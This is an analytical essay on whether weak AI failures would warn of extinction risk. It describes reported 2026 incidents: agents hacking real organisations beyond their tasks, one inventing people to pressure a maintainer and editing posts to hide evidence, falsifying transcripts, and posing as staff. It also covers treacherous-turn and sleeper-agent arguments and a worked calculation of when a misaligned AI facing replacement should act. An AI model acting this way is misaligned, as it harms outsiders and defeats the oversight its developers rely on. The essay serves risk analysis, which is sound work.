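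Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought the research would be useful to everyone on the board and were inclined to help their "peers". Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly took part. They seldom seemed to want to deceive people. Fortune (2026) reported that a Hugging Face employee who had worked on the company's own analysis said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was behaving somewhat cautiously.

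OpenAI traces the conduct partly to training. It reviewed its records and found that cheating had increased during the training runs behind the research model, and that some of the cheating had earned a reward and so become more likely. The set-up also mattered, since in a test OpenAI built afterwards, the tendency to break into outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when models ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses.

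The findings on motive are better than anything available for ChaosGPT, but they have limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could not question the main model. They had to leave much of the reading to AI systems, which were often unreliable. The questions they had agreed on with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances, which is probably the most important question about them for anyone worried about extinction.

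### The tests at AISI and Anthropic

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a smaller incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one hacking challenge by seven models, which the institute had deliberately given internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

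In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people who pressed the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour started, and ended every run within an hour. The institute has found no real-world harm, but it writes that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

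AISI concluded that the agent did all this to complete its task. In some runs, faulty instructions had led it to think that no permitted solution existed, but it behaved the same way in runs where it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI cannot yet say when the agent understood that the people it was deceiving were real.

Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, out of 141,006, in which Claude models broke into three organisations. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them.

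- In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. It used that company's passwords to go further into its infrastructure. The public registry's own security systems removed the package after about an hour.
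- An internal research model broke into a third company's application, concluded that the target was real, and stopped without being told to.

Nobody at Anthropic intervened in any of these runs, because nobody there knew about them. The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to contact had not noticed either. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter that the earliest incident, in April, had gone undetected for about three months. The delay was in fact longer, because in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

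In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models seemed to believe that everything they attacked was part of a simulation. In September it revised this view and wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but mostly continued, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Copies that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

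Anthropic's new diagnosis was "biased reasoning", meaning that the model read the evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and "recklessness", meaning that it was willing to press on with the task even if someone might get hurt. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to avoid oversight. The revision matters for whether to call the model misaligned, because better information would correct an AI that had honestly mistaken a real company for a fictional one, but an AI that keeps finding reasons to believe the company is fictional will go on attacking it even after the information improves.

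How often models behaved like this varied enormously.

| Review | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action against real targets | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, all seven models | 122 | 10 | 8% |
| AISI, Mythos 5 only | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol only | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Anthropic's first review | 141,006 | 6 | 0.004% |

AISI's overall share is about 1,900 times Anthropic's, probably in part because AISI ran one hard challenge with the internet open, while Anthropic counted every run in which Claude might have been able to get online. Neither figure describes ordinary use. A model's misalignment, like its ability, depends on the circumstances. When Anthropic rebuilt one of the situations as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time.

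### The autumn

Later findings are similar, though the evidence is thinner. On 28 September AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

In October, agents targeted a real website during an experiment that was not a hacking test. A Russian-language account, AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, relays a report from the news site BleepingComputer. The research company Trajectory Labs had asked agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. About 40 of them began probing the website of Epoch AI, the research organisation that owns the benchmark. Epoch noticed and set up a channel for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours it recorded 36,411 requests to a decoy, 487 messages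 and more than 200 attempts to open private grading logs. Some agents posed as Epoch employees, and blocking their direct route to the site led them to look for others.

Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this. If the account is accurate, it is evidence against the claim that such agents attack outsiders only because someone has put them in an attacking role. However, these agents had an unusually strong instruction to persist.

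The reason for the behaviour is least clear in a case that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November. An agent whose working memory had just been reset wrote scripts that would secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. Unlike the harmful acts in the other cases, this would not have helped with the task. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes OpenAI's guess that the behaviour came from training meant to make models resist manipulation, though the company says it is uncertain.

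Nobody has a good count of such events. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents, while METR had documented dozens across the major companies, according to The Decoder. The two figures can hardly refer to the same kind of event. Some suspected incidents have nothing to do with AI. After a run of technology failures in November, the US homeland security secretary passed on a suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* traces the failures to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

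### More able than ChaosGPT, and less hostile

ChaosGPT had a murderous goal but could do little more than search the web and tweet. The agents of 2026 could break into well-defended companies, though none is known to have expressed a wish to harm humanity. They also did things that neither their developers nor their testers wanted, whereas ChaosGPT did roughly what its user asked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

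The agents don't fit either row of the earlier grid, which sorted AI systems by whether their hostility came from an instruction or from training. The investigators found that they had learned to pursue a test result with too little regard for anyone in the way. METR's president wrote *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) for a hearing titled "Rogue AI", which suggests a machine with plans of its own rather than one too intent on passing a test.

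### Measured against RAND's requirements

None of these agents had RAND's first requirement, the objective of causing extinction, which is also the easiest one to supply.

They also took over only servers and accounts, not key physical systems such as weapons, chemical plants or robots. The Hugging Face attack did show skill at getting through software defences, which is one way to reach such systems. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. Even if he is right, the swarm would control physical machines only where the hijacked computers run them.

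These cases come closest to meeting RAND's third requirement, the ability to hide and to persuade. The agent at AISI lied to people and hid evidence of what it had done, but it failed to persuade the maintainer whose approval it needed. In the Hugging Face incident, about 7 percent of the transcripts that investigators examined contained falsified entries. The falsifications they could detect were small trials, and the agents said their target was the scoring program.

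The long delays in discovery are only limited evidence that an AI could secretly gather the means to kill everyone. Claude made no attempt to conceal the January break-in, which went unnoticed for seven months because nobody had checked the right records. An AI preparing to kill everyone would have to escape much closer attention. The agents were most successful at persuading other agents, hundreds of which joined an attack they recognised as wrong. That would help a group of AIs act together, but in RAND's scenarios they must also fool people.

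Nothing in these incidents comes near the fourth requirement, continued operation without humans. The agents ran on computers that people powered and maintained, and their attack faded when their runs ended. The one small sign of persistence came on 19 July, when agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to an OpenAI system. That material had lasted only on machines that OpenAI kept running.

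The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the Hindustan Times summit in November that OpenAI had lost control of a big part of its own computing infrastructure. A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents for weeks, but began shutting them out within a day of the alert. The incident meets the panel's definition if failing to do any one of those three things is enough. It would not meet a definition that required the loss to be permanent, as the definition of disempowerment does.

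### Weak against whom?

ChaosGPT and the Hugging Face agents are both weak by the definition used for extinction, since neither could have killed or disempowered humanity. The same definition would also class as weak a future AI that could bring down a national government, or kill a billion people before being stopped. Counting deaths doesn't separate the known cases, because none of them is reported to have killed anyone.

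Calling a system weak or strong is more informative when the opponent is named. The Hugging Face agents were weak against humanity, but strong enough against a company with professional security staff to take over parts of its production systems in half a day. Success against a company also depends on the particular defender and on luck. Mythos 5 got into a security company whose scanner had trusted the wrong package, but at AISI one careful maintainer defeated it.

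The incidents cannot show how far these agents were from being able to kill everyone, because none of them tried. An AI could get much better at hacking without getting any closer to running a power station, so rapid progress in one skill is weak evidence of when the first extinction-capable AI will arrive. Such progress can still let a misaligned AI overpower a company sooner. For the organisations in Anthropic's records, that became possible no later than January 2026.

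## Would the failures of weak systems warn of a capable one?

The break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody, and people could study it afterwards. A harmful but survivable failure like this is a warning shot if it could alert people to a larger danger. Warning shots help prevent extinction only if misaligned AIs reveal their misalignment while they are still too weak to defeat humanity, and people then change what they are doing. There are good reasons to doubt that either will happen.

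### Alexander's race

Scott Alexander's case for optimism, published on Astral Codex Ten in March 2023, depends on which of two kinds of AI comes first. His "world-killer" has to invent superweapons and use them alone, while hiding from people who would shut it down if they noticed. Einstein and von Neumann weren't clever enough to do that, so he expects many generations of AI before the world-killer, including some as clever as the greatest human geniuses or cleverer. As an illustration, he suggests imagining genius-level AI in the 2030s and world-killers in the 2040s.

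People should be able to get useful work out of these intermediate AIs. The AIs might have no goals of their own, or goals that match ours in the situations where people use them. They might also want something else but be so much weaker than humanity that they cooperate under pressure or in return for something. Alexander sees four ways in which this could save us:

- Millions of these AIs might solve alignment, doing what would take humans centuries.
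- People might learn from each generation's failures, and the remedies might work well enough on the next.
- The failures might frighten everyone into slowing AI down.
- AIs only slightly less intelligent than the world-killer might block its routes in advance, for example by developing vaccines for a virus it could have turned into a weapon.

Learning from failures and taking fright both require failures that people can see. The other two could work without any.

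Alexander asks whether an AI that could kill everyone while working in secret will come before or after AIs that could work out how to prevent this, given all the computing power, data and human cooperation they need. He thinks the dangerous AI will come later, but he still put the chance that AI kills us at about 33 percent.

His optimism depends partly on how he defines the first AI that could kill all humans. An AI that could never have invented a superweapon might still be able to do it with ordinary weapons if governments and companies handed it their factories and armies. Fewer generations of helpful AI would come before such a system than before one that could invent a superweapon.

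### Sleeper agents

In Alexander's pessimistic version, some or all of the intermediate AIs are sleeper agents. He compares them to an American who is secretly devoted to the Soviet cause. A foolish one would announce his loyalty publicly, or set off a homemade bomb at a military base and go to prison. A clever one would pretend to be a patriot, spend years getting into the CIA and wait for a chance to pass on secrets. Few humans can keep this up, because they lie badly, grow fond of their colleagues and want families, but an AI with one overriding aim might do better.

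If the intermediate AIs are sleeper agents, they will respond to a request to solve alignment with a convincing but wrong answer. Fixing faults as they appear will make the AIs less clumsy without removing the faults that help them deceive people, so a disaster will frighten people in time only by luck. Asking these AIs for protection would be like staffing an anti-Soviet unit with Soviet spies. They might even build the AI that kills everyone while appearing to do ordinary research.

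Which version is right depends on several assumptions, including how coherent the intermediate AIs are. An AI can plan a betrayal for years if it pursues a single goal in everything it does, but not if it is only a bundle of habits. Alexander expects us to die if AIs become coherent at around IQ 150, and to muddle through if they become coherent at around IQ 1,000. He thought coherence was at least as likely to increase gradually as suddenly.

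He also asks whether AIs would side with one another or with people. The cake-baking AI that secretly wants sugar crystals could propose an alliance to a steak-making robot that secretly wants protein crystals, with half the Earth for each. It could just as well offer to show its makers what had gone wrong with it, in exchange for a million dollars to spend on crystals. Alexander thought a revolt by millions of AIs would take so much discussion that people could notice and react. But people can notice AIs talking and fail to react, as OpenAI's staff did before the Hugging Face attack. That attack provides little evidence about alliances between AIs with different goals, because its agents were mostly copies of one model and all wanted much the same thing.

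Another assumption is that people can check a solution to alignment more easily than they can find one. It took Newton to invent calculus, but anyone who uses it can confirm that it works. However, it took Einstein to notice that Newton's theory of gravity was subtly wrong, and a sleeper agent would try to make its error subtle. Alexander hopes that people will be able to try out some of the possible solutions on test systems.

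The easier superweapons are to make, the less time people would have between the first AIs able to solve alignment and the first world-killer. That time would be very short if an AI only slightly cleverer than the best humans could invent nanotechnology. If nanotechnology is impossible, there may never be a world-killer, and the danger would come from AIs that already run much of the economy and the armed forces. The speed of AI progress also matters, because a sudden jump from below human level to far above it would skip the generations of AI that could help solve alignment. Alexander took some comfort from how gradual progress had been up to 2023.

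He also asked what would happen if people caught a few sleeper agents. They might conclude that they could no longer tell which AIs to trust, or they might decide that one cake-making robot had gone mad and the others were fine. That second reaction would be like a carmaker refusing to recall a faulty model, except that here the cars would help cover up the fault. He wasn't very optimistic, but the alarm over Bing's chatbot had encouraged him a little. He had also learned from the coronavirus that people can go from underreacting to overreacting very quickly.

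### The treacherous turn

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a hypothetical world in which people learn the wrong lesson from AI accidents. A driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic and a military drone fires at civilians. Investigators blame errors of judgement, so engineers build smarter systems, which have fewer accidents. After years of this, people have solid evidence that smarter AI is safer. Then a research group builds an AI that behaves well in every test and releases it, and it kills everyone.

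Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn," in which a weak AI cooperates, and cooperates better as it gets smarter, until it is strong enough to win and turns on people without warning. On this account, the failures people see come only from systems that don't plan or can't hide their intentions. Sailors planning a mutiny likewise keep quiet until enough of them have joined, so the captain doesn't see smaller mutinies first.

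It follows that good behaviour in tests can raise confidence only so far. Suppose that before testing a model, its developers think there is a 60 percent chance that it is safe, a 30 percent chance that it is openly misaligned and a 10 percent chance that it is misaligned and will imitate a safe model. If it passes tests that would catch any open misalignment, the chance that it is safe rises to

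0.60 / (0.60 + 0.10) ≈ 0.86.

A thousand more tests of the same kind would leave the figure at 86 percent, because a safe model and an unsafe model that imitates it well would both pass all of them.

If AIs become able to overpower humans before they learn to hide their motives, there should be warnings right up to the dangerous moment. If they learn to hide first, the warnings will stop early, and people will have to guess the motives of capable AIs from the behaviour of weaker ones that couldn't conceal theirs. Outsiders would be unable to tell whether the warnings had stopped because of better training or because the AIs were hiding. The agents of 2026 either couldn't hide reliably or saw little need to, since many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and then joined it.

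Bostrom warns against reading the idea too narrowly, because an AI that expected its makers to replace it with another that had similar goals might not mind being switched off. It could even malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who examined it would think they had learned something and trust its successor more. War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* describes something faintly similar in the Hugging Face incident. Some agents set hidden tripwires to watch a grader they believed existed and pass on the results, though they understood that this could end their own runs. One reasoned: "Our own utility may be already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

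A treacherous turn can also happen without any earlier deceit. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI tries to make its sponsor happy by doing excellent work. It has no hidden plan for anyone to discover until it becomes intelligent enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would make the sponsor happier.

### Acting early at poor odds

A misaligned AI may have reason to act before it is likely to succeed. *Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning?*, a question posted on a forum, describes an AI at 70 to 120 percent of human level whose goal would be best served by destroying humanity. The AI would probably fail if it tried. But its testers may discard it when they finish, and stronger AIs with different goals are already in development, so a poor chance now may be the best it will ever get. The person who posted it hoped that a failed plan that "only" killed 100,000 people would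 make the rest of the world more careful.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2019 paper on how trained systems might acquire goals of their own, argues that an AI has a reason to feign good behaviour only if it expects the threat of modification to go away eventually. That expectation may be wrong, and an AI that overestimated its chances might give itself away by striking too soon.

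*Can the AI afford to wait* suggests that an AI would weigh how fast its goal is likely to change against how fast its chances are improving. The post gives no figures, but the earlier toy example can supply some. In the version where the odds of success grow tenfold every two years, the AI reaches an even chance in year 14. Suppose that each year there is also a probability q that training changes its goal or its makers replace it. If it cares only about winning with its present goal, it should act in the year t that maximises

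(1 − q)^t × p(t),

where p(t) is its chance of success in that year.

| Yearly risk that its goal changes or its makers replace it | Best time to act | Chance of success then |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Year 16 | 91% |
| 30% | Between years 14 and 15 | 69% |
| 50% | Between years 13 and 14 | 40% |
| 70% | At once | Whatever it is at the time |

An AI whose chances are improving this quickly should be willing to wait, even at considerable risk, before it tries anything desperate. But a model that its developers have stopped improving may have nothing to gain from waiting, and if they plan to retire it soon, it should act immediately even if it is very unlikely to succeed. By this argument, a model near the end of its life is the most likely to give a warning.

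The calculation leaves out what an AI loses if it fails. The cake-baking AI already gets most of what it wants from cake, so it would be foolish to risk that on an attempt that would probably fail. Readers of the post objected that very few people try to conquer the world, and that an AI of roughly human ability could instead bargain or work for what it wants. They also disagreed about how rational such systems would be. One thought that any AI with more than about a 5 percent chance of permanently disempowering humanity would reason well. Another expected rationality to vary, with some systems breaking out early even when it was unwise. This variation would help provide warnings, since one rash system can reveal a problem that patient ones share, provided that people don't dismiss it as an anomaly.

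*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an AI that weighs the downsides of a confrontation against the danger of a shutdown, but it assumes that every confrontation succeeds, so it doesn't help answer this question. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) is more useful. He points out that an AI doesn't have to attempt sabotage before it is able to win, and that doing so is hard because it must do something forbidden and get away with it while people still control it. It needs far less deceit if it does nothing wrong until an obvious opportunity appears. But if it does its safety work properly while it waits, it may help people defend themselves against it. A patient sleeper agent would then give no warning but might still do some of the useful work that Alexander is counting on.

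### Five stages and 2.6 percent

A critic of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would be very surprised if AI went from harmless to destroying the world without a near miss in between. An AI might fail in a bid for power, attempt one inside a staged test, or carry out a plot that killed many people. Researchers might also discover an AI's intentions by examining its inner workings. The critic expects something worse than Chernobyl to happen first, and counts such warnings as one of five stages that must all go wrong before misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone.

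| What could save humanity | Chance that it does | Chance that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 0.9 |
| Ordinary training prevents catastrophic misalignment | 70% | 0.3 |
| Better alignment methods solve the problem | 70% | 0.3 |
| People shut AI down after a near miss | 60% | 0.4 |
| The AI turns out to be unable to do it | 20% | 0.8 |

Multiplying the last column gives

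0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026, or 2.6 percent.

This figure includes disempowerment, although the critic calls it a figure for extinction. Without the near-miss stage, it would be about 6.5 percent. Elsewhere the critic describes the chance of a shutdown as roughly even, which would make the total 3.2 percent. These figures exclude the chance that people use AI to cause extinction or disempowerment in other ways, which the critic puts at about 8 percent.

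Multiplying the figures is correct even if the stages are not independent, as long as each figure assumes that the earlier safeguards have already failed. The critic says the figures do assume this, but such figures are hard to estimate. If ordinary training and better alignment methods have both failed, the most likely reason may be that AIs hide their aims well, and such AIs would also have fewer near misses.

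Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1 in 4 chance that misaligned AIs are good at hiding.

| | Ordinary training fails | Better methods fail | No near miss saves humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AIs hide well (1 in 4) | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| They hide badly (3 in 4) | 10% | 10% | 20% |

Averaged over the two cases, the failure rates are 30, 30 and 40 percent, the same as the critic's. But the chance that all three safeguards fail is

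(1/4 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 1) + (3/4 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 0.20,

instead of 0.036. With the critic's other two stages, the total comes to about 15 percent. Once both alignment stages have failed in this example, a near miss saves humanity only about 3 percent of the time, rather than 60.

The example deliberately makes the connection very strong. A connection could also work the other way, because a crudely misaligned AI might blunder early and often. Still, 2.6 percent is a reasonable estimate only for someone who would keep 60 percent for the near-miss stage after imagining that the best alignment methods had failed.

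Yudkowsky and Soares reply on their book's website that an AI able to kill everyone won't make clumsy mistakes, so any warning will probably come from a much dumber one, and people may not act on it. The critic agrees about the capable AI but expects its dumber predecessors to make the mistakes. They disagree more sharply about how people would respond to those mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the Covid pandemic didn't lead to stricter rules for laboratories. The critic thinks a ban on a new technology that had just killed millions would be much easier to get.

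### What makes people act on an accident

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, considers whether accidents could lead humanity to ban research into more powerful AI. An accident might convince people that the danger is real, and might give rival governments and companies an obvious point at which to stop together. Larger accidents are more persuasive but less likely. Suppose an accident that kills ten people has a 90 percent chance of happening in time and, if it happens, a 1 percent chance of producing a ban. Suppose also that an accident that kills a million has a 5 percent chance of happening in time and, if it happens, a 50 percent chance of producing a ban. The small accident then gives a 0.9 percent chance of a ban, and the large one 2.5 percent.

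Cappelen and colleagues think a large accident would serve as a warning only if it were also clearly the AI's doing and hard to prevent with a small change to the system. People will always be tempted to blame human error or to replace the faulty part.

Harm from a technology has sometimes led people to abandon or limit it, but not always. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and a few nuclear accidents made reactors much harder to build. But air pollution kills about seven million people a year and cars kill over a million, and nobody has banned either. No accident has held back a technology for thousands of years, the period that interests Cappelen and colleagues.

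Self-driving cars are a closer precedent. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports that Uber stopped its tests within nine days of a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, and that collisions involving Cruise's cars fell almost to zero after that company was suspended in October 2023. The study found no comparable restraint after the release of deepfake tools, which anonymous users anywhere could run. It includes only three fatal crashes, but its explanation is plausible: an identifiable company that controls its cars can stop them, and regulators and customers can press it to do so. Developers of the most advanced AI are in a similar position while they keep their models to themselves. But OpenAI expects many outside models, some open-source, to match the abilities of the Hugging Face agents soon. If an open-source model went wrong, nobody might be able to stop every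 copy.

### After July 2026

Several earlier incidents could have served as warnings. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, lists some of them:

- In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude to do 80 to 90 percent of the work in several attacks.
- Between December and February, someone used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records.
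- In April, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos Preview had escaped from a test environment and posted on public web pages without instruction.

The first of these led to a sleepy hearing in Congress, and the other two led to very little. The essay suggests that the Hugging Face attack may have drawn attention partly because it made a good story and partly because the companies stressed that it mattered. Anthropic had reported the Mythos escape deep inside a 244-page document, whereas OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Smaller signs had not been enough even inside OpenAI, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some of them could have led it to respond earlier.

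This time OpenAI reacted within weeks. It halted part of its training for two weeks and then kept its largest planned runs on hold, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August. Smaller runs and product work continued. OpenAI also delayed Astra because of the model's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a leading developer had publicly slowed a model over such a concern. In September, after Astra's release, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October after cutting off internet access and setting teams of agents to look for ways out, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and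 Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in a separate review and had not verified the repairs.

The political response was broad, but the measures were mostly voluntary. Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI’s model going rogue* reported in July that President Trump had suggested further controls, and that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including the head of Anthropic, had signed a petition for ways to "buy time". On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary agreement with Trump on independent checks of their most powerful models. Інше ТВ's *Бунт алгоритмів* (2026), a Ukrainian survey, reports that Anthropic later proposed a law under which a court could stop a model that threatened to kill more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage. ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* reported that more than 20 state attorneys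 general had urged Congress to regulate, but Trump rejected what he called "overly burdensome regulation".

These events give some reason to hope that warnings change behaviour. An incident that hurt nobody led a company to interrupt valuable work, twice. But the pauses lasted only weeks, the company decided when to end them, and a second escape followed the first set of new safeguards. The near-miss stage in the critic's estimate requires people to shut AI down everywhere and keep it shut down, and nobody came close to that in 2026. However, the incident was far less serious than a failed attempt to kill everyone, so we can't infer from it how people would react to one.

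Competition was the most common reason for doubt. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, said in eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* that a company weakens its position in the race if it slows down voluntarily. Alexander agreed in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. He thought that removing any one company would slow AI by less than 10 percent, and might speed it up if the company's staff and computing power went to the leader. He wanted developers to say openly that they would support a coordinated slowdown. War on the Rocks warned that the industry's calls to slow down could turn into "performative restraint".

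People also disagreed about what the incident was a warning of. *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, took it as proof that misalignment had reached the real world, and called for alignment research, oversight of unreleased models and compulsory reporting of incidents. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, objected to words such as "rogue". In her view, people had directed the models to do the task and given them the access they needed, and the fault lay in the reward. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argued that self-serving hype was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. Others feared that governments would regulate hacking and ignore the loss of control. The incident was clearly the work of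 AI, but people could still argue that a better test environment would have prevented it. Cappelen and colleagues expect explanations of this sort to get in the way of a ban.

Warnings that stay inside a company can't alert anyone else. CNAS cites Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt, who points out that companies are under more pressure to disclose incidents that harm outsiders than those confined to their own systems. In October, Anthropic revealed that one of its models had sent Philadelphia's police a false report of a murder, and that it had waited more than two months to tell them. Days later, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*, a new White House task force told the industry to report such cases to the federal authorities immediately or face the consequences. Guidance that three US agencies published on 16 October was still voluntary, but it defines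 a "control incident" as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaks the limits on its task or on human oversight without being told to. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* calls for countries to record near misses in a common form as well, so that an evaluator in one country can learn from what nearly happened in another.

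## How much do the definitions move the probabilities?

The critic's 2.6 percent covered extinction and disempowerment together, so nobody can tell how much of it belongs to each. The estimate in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is easier to break down because it gives a probability for each of six premises on the path to an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each probability, like the critic's figures, assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

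### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument is about what Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they have a fairly accurate idea of what they could do with more power.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
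|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of those in use do seek power, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
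| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

With the same beliefs, Carlsmith could therefore have answered "13.5 percent" if asked about very costly failures and "5.4 percent" if asked about disempowerment. The difference of about 8 points is the probability he gave to failures that cost more than a trillion dollars (roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina) but stop short of disempowering humanity, which he thought more likely than failures that do disempower it.

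The last step hardly changes his total, because he thought that humanity's involuntary disempowerment would almost certainly ruin its future. Someone who thought the AIs had an even chance of making good use of the future would get 2.7 percent instead of 5.1, and their forecast for existential catastrophe would be half their forecast for disempowerment.

None of the six premises mentions anybody dying. To get from disempowerment to extinction, we can borrow Redwood Research's guess that a takeover has a 25 percent chance of ending in extinction:

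5.4% × 0.25 ≈ 1.4%.

This is rough, because Redwood's takeover and Carlsmith's disempowerment are not quite the same event. But it means that the same view of the future can give a probability anywhere from 1.4 to 13.5 percent, depending on what counts as the start of the bad outcome.

The probability also depends on what we assume. If we assume that APS systems become feasible by 2070, it rises from 5.1 percent to 7.9 percent. If we also assume that they have already caused a trillion dollars of damage, it rises to 38 percent.

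In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 percent, but he gave no new figures for the separate premises. Suppose the new total was exactly 10 percent. If he left the last two premises unchanged, the chance of a trillion-dollar failure must have risen from 13.5 to about 26 percent. If he changed only the last two, the chance of such a failure stayed at 13.5 percent, but the chance of it becoming an existential catastrophe rose from 38 to about 74 percent. It would make sense to put more effort into preventing failures in the first case, and into recovering from them in the second.

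The revision doubled his estimate, while counting only extinction, rather than trillion-dollar failures, divides it by ten. Both changes are smaller than the range that comes from his uncertainty about the six premises. When he put low and high guesses into all of them, the totals ran from about 1 to about 40 percent. Definitions explain only part of why estimates differ, but people can remove that part just by stating which definition they are using.

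### One person's answers

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, said on a podcast in 2023 that he saw a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover that would leave many or most people dead, and perhaps a 50/50 chance of "doom" shortly after AI reached human level. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* put the 50 percent in its headline. Christiano then published answers to several versions of the question, partly because people had misread the numbers. In the table, "powerful AI" means AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

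| Outcome | Christiano's probability in 2023 |
|---|---|
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% |
| Those systems, or later ones that AIs build, take over | 22% |
| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI because of a takeover | 11% |
| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI, from a takeover or from other dangers such as a more destructive war | 20% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% |

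The last figure is the sum of 22 percent for takeover, 9 percent for deaths without a takeover, and 15 percent for other permanent mistakes, such as a lasting dystopia. It is more than four times the 11 percent for mass death through takeover, yet either figure could be called his "P(doom)".

None of the figures is a probability of extinction. Christiano used "most humans" to mean more than half, so a disaster that killed five billion people and left three billion alive would count. His estimate of the chance of extinction within those ten years can be at most 20 percent, and could be far lower.

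His ten years also start when powerful AI arrives, not in 2023. Suppose there is an even chance that it arrives by 2040, and that the 20 percent applies whenever it arrives. The chance that it arrives by then and most people die within the following ten years is

0.5 × 20% = 10%.

Someone who quoted the 20 percent as a forecast for 2050 would have doubled it.

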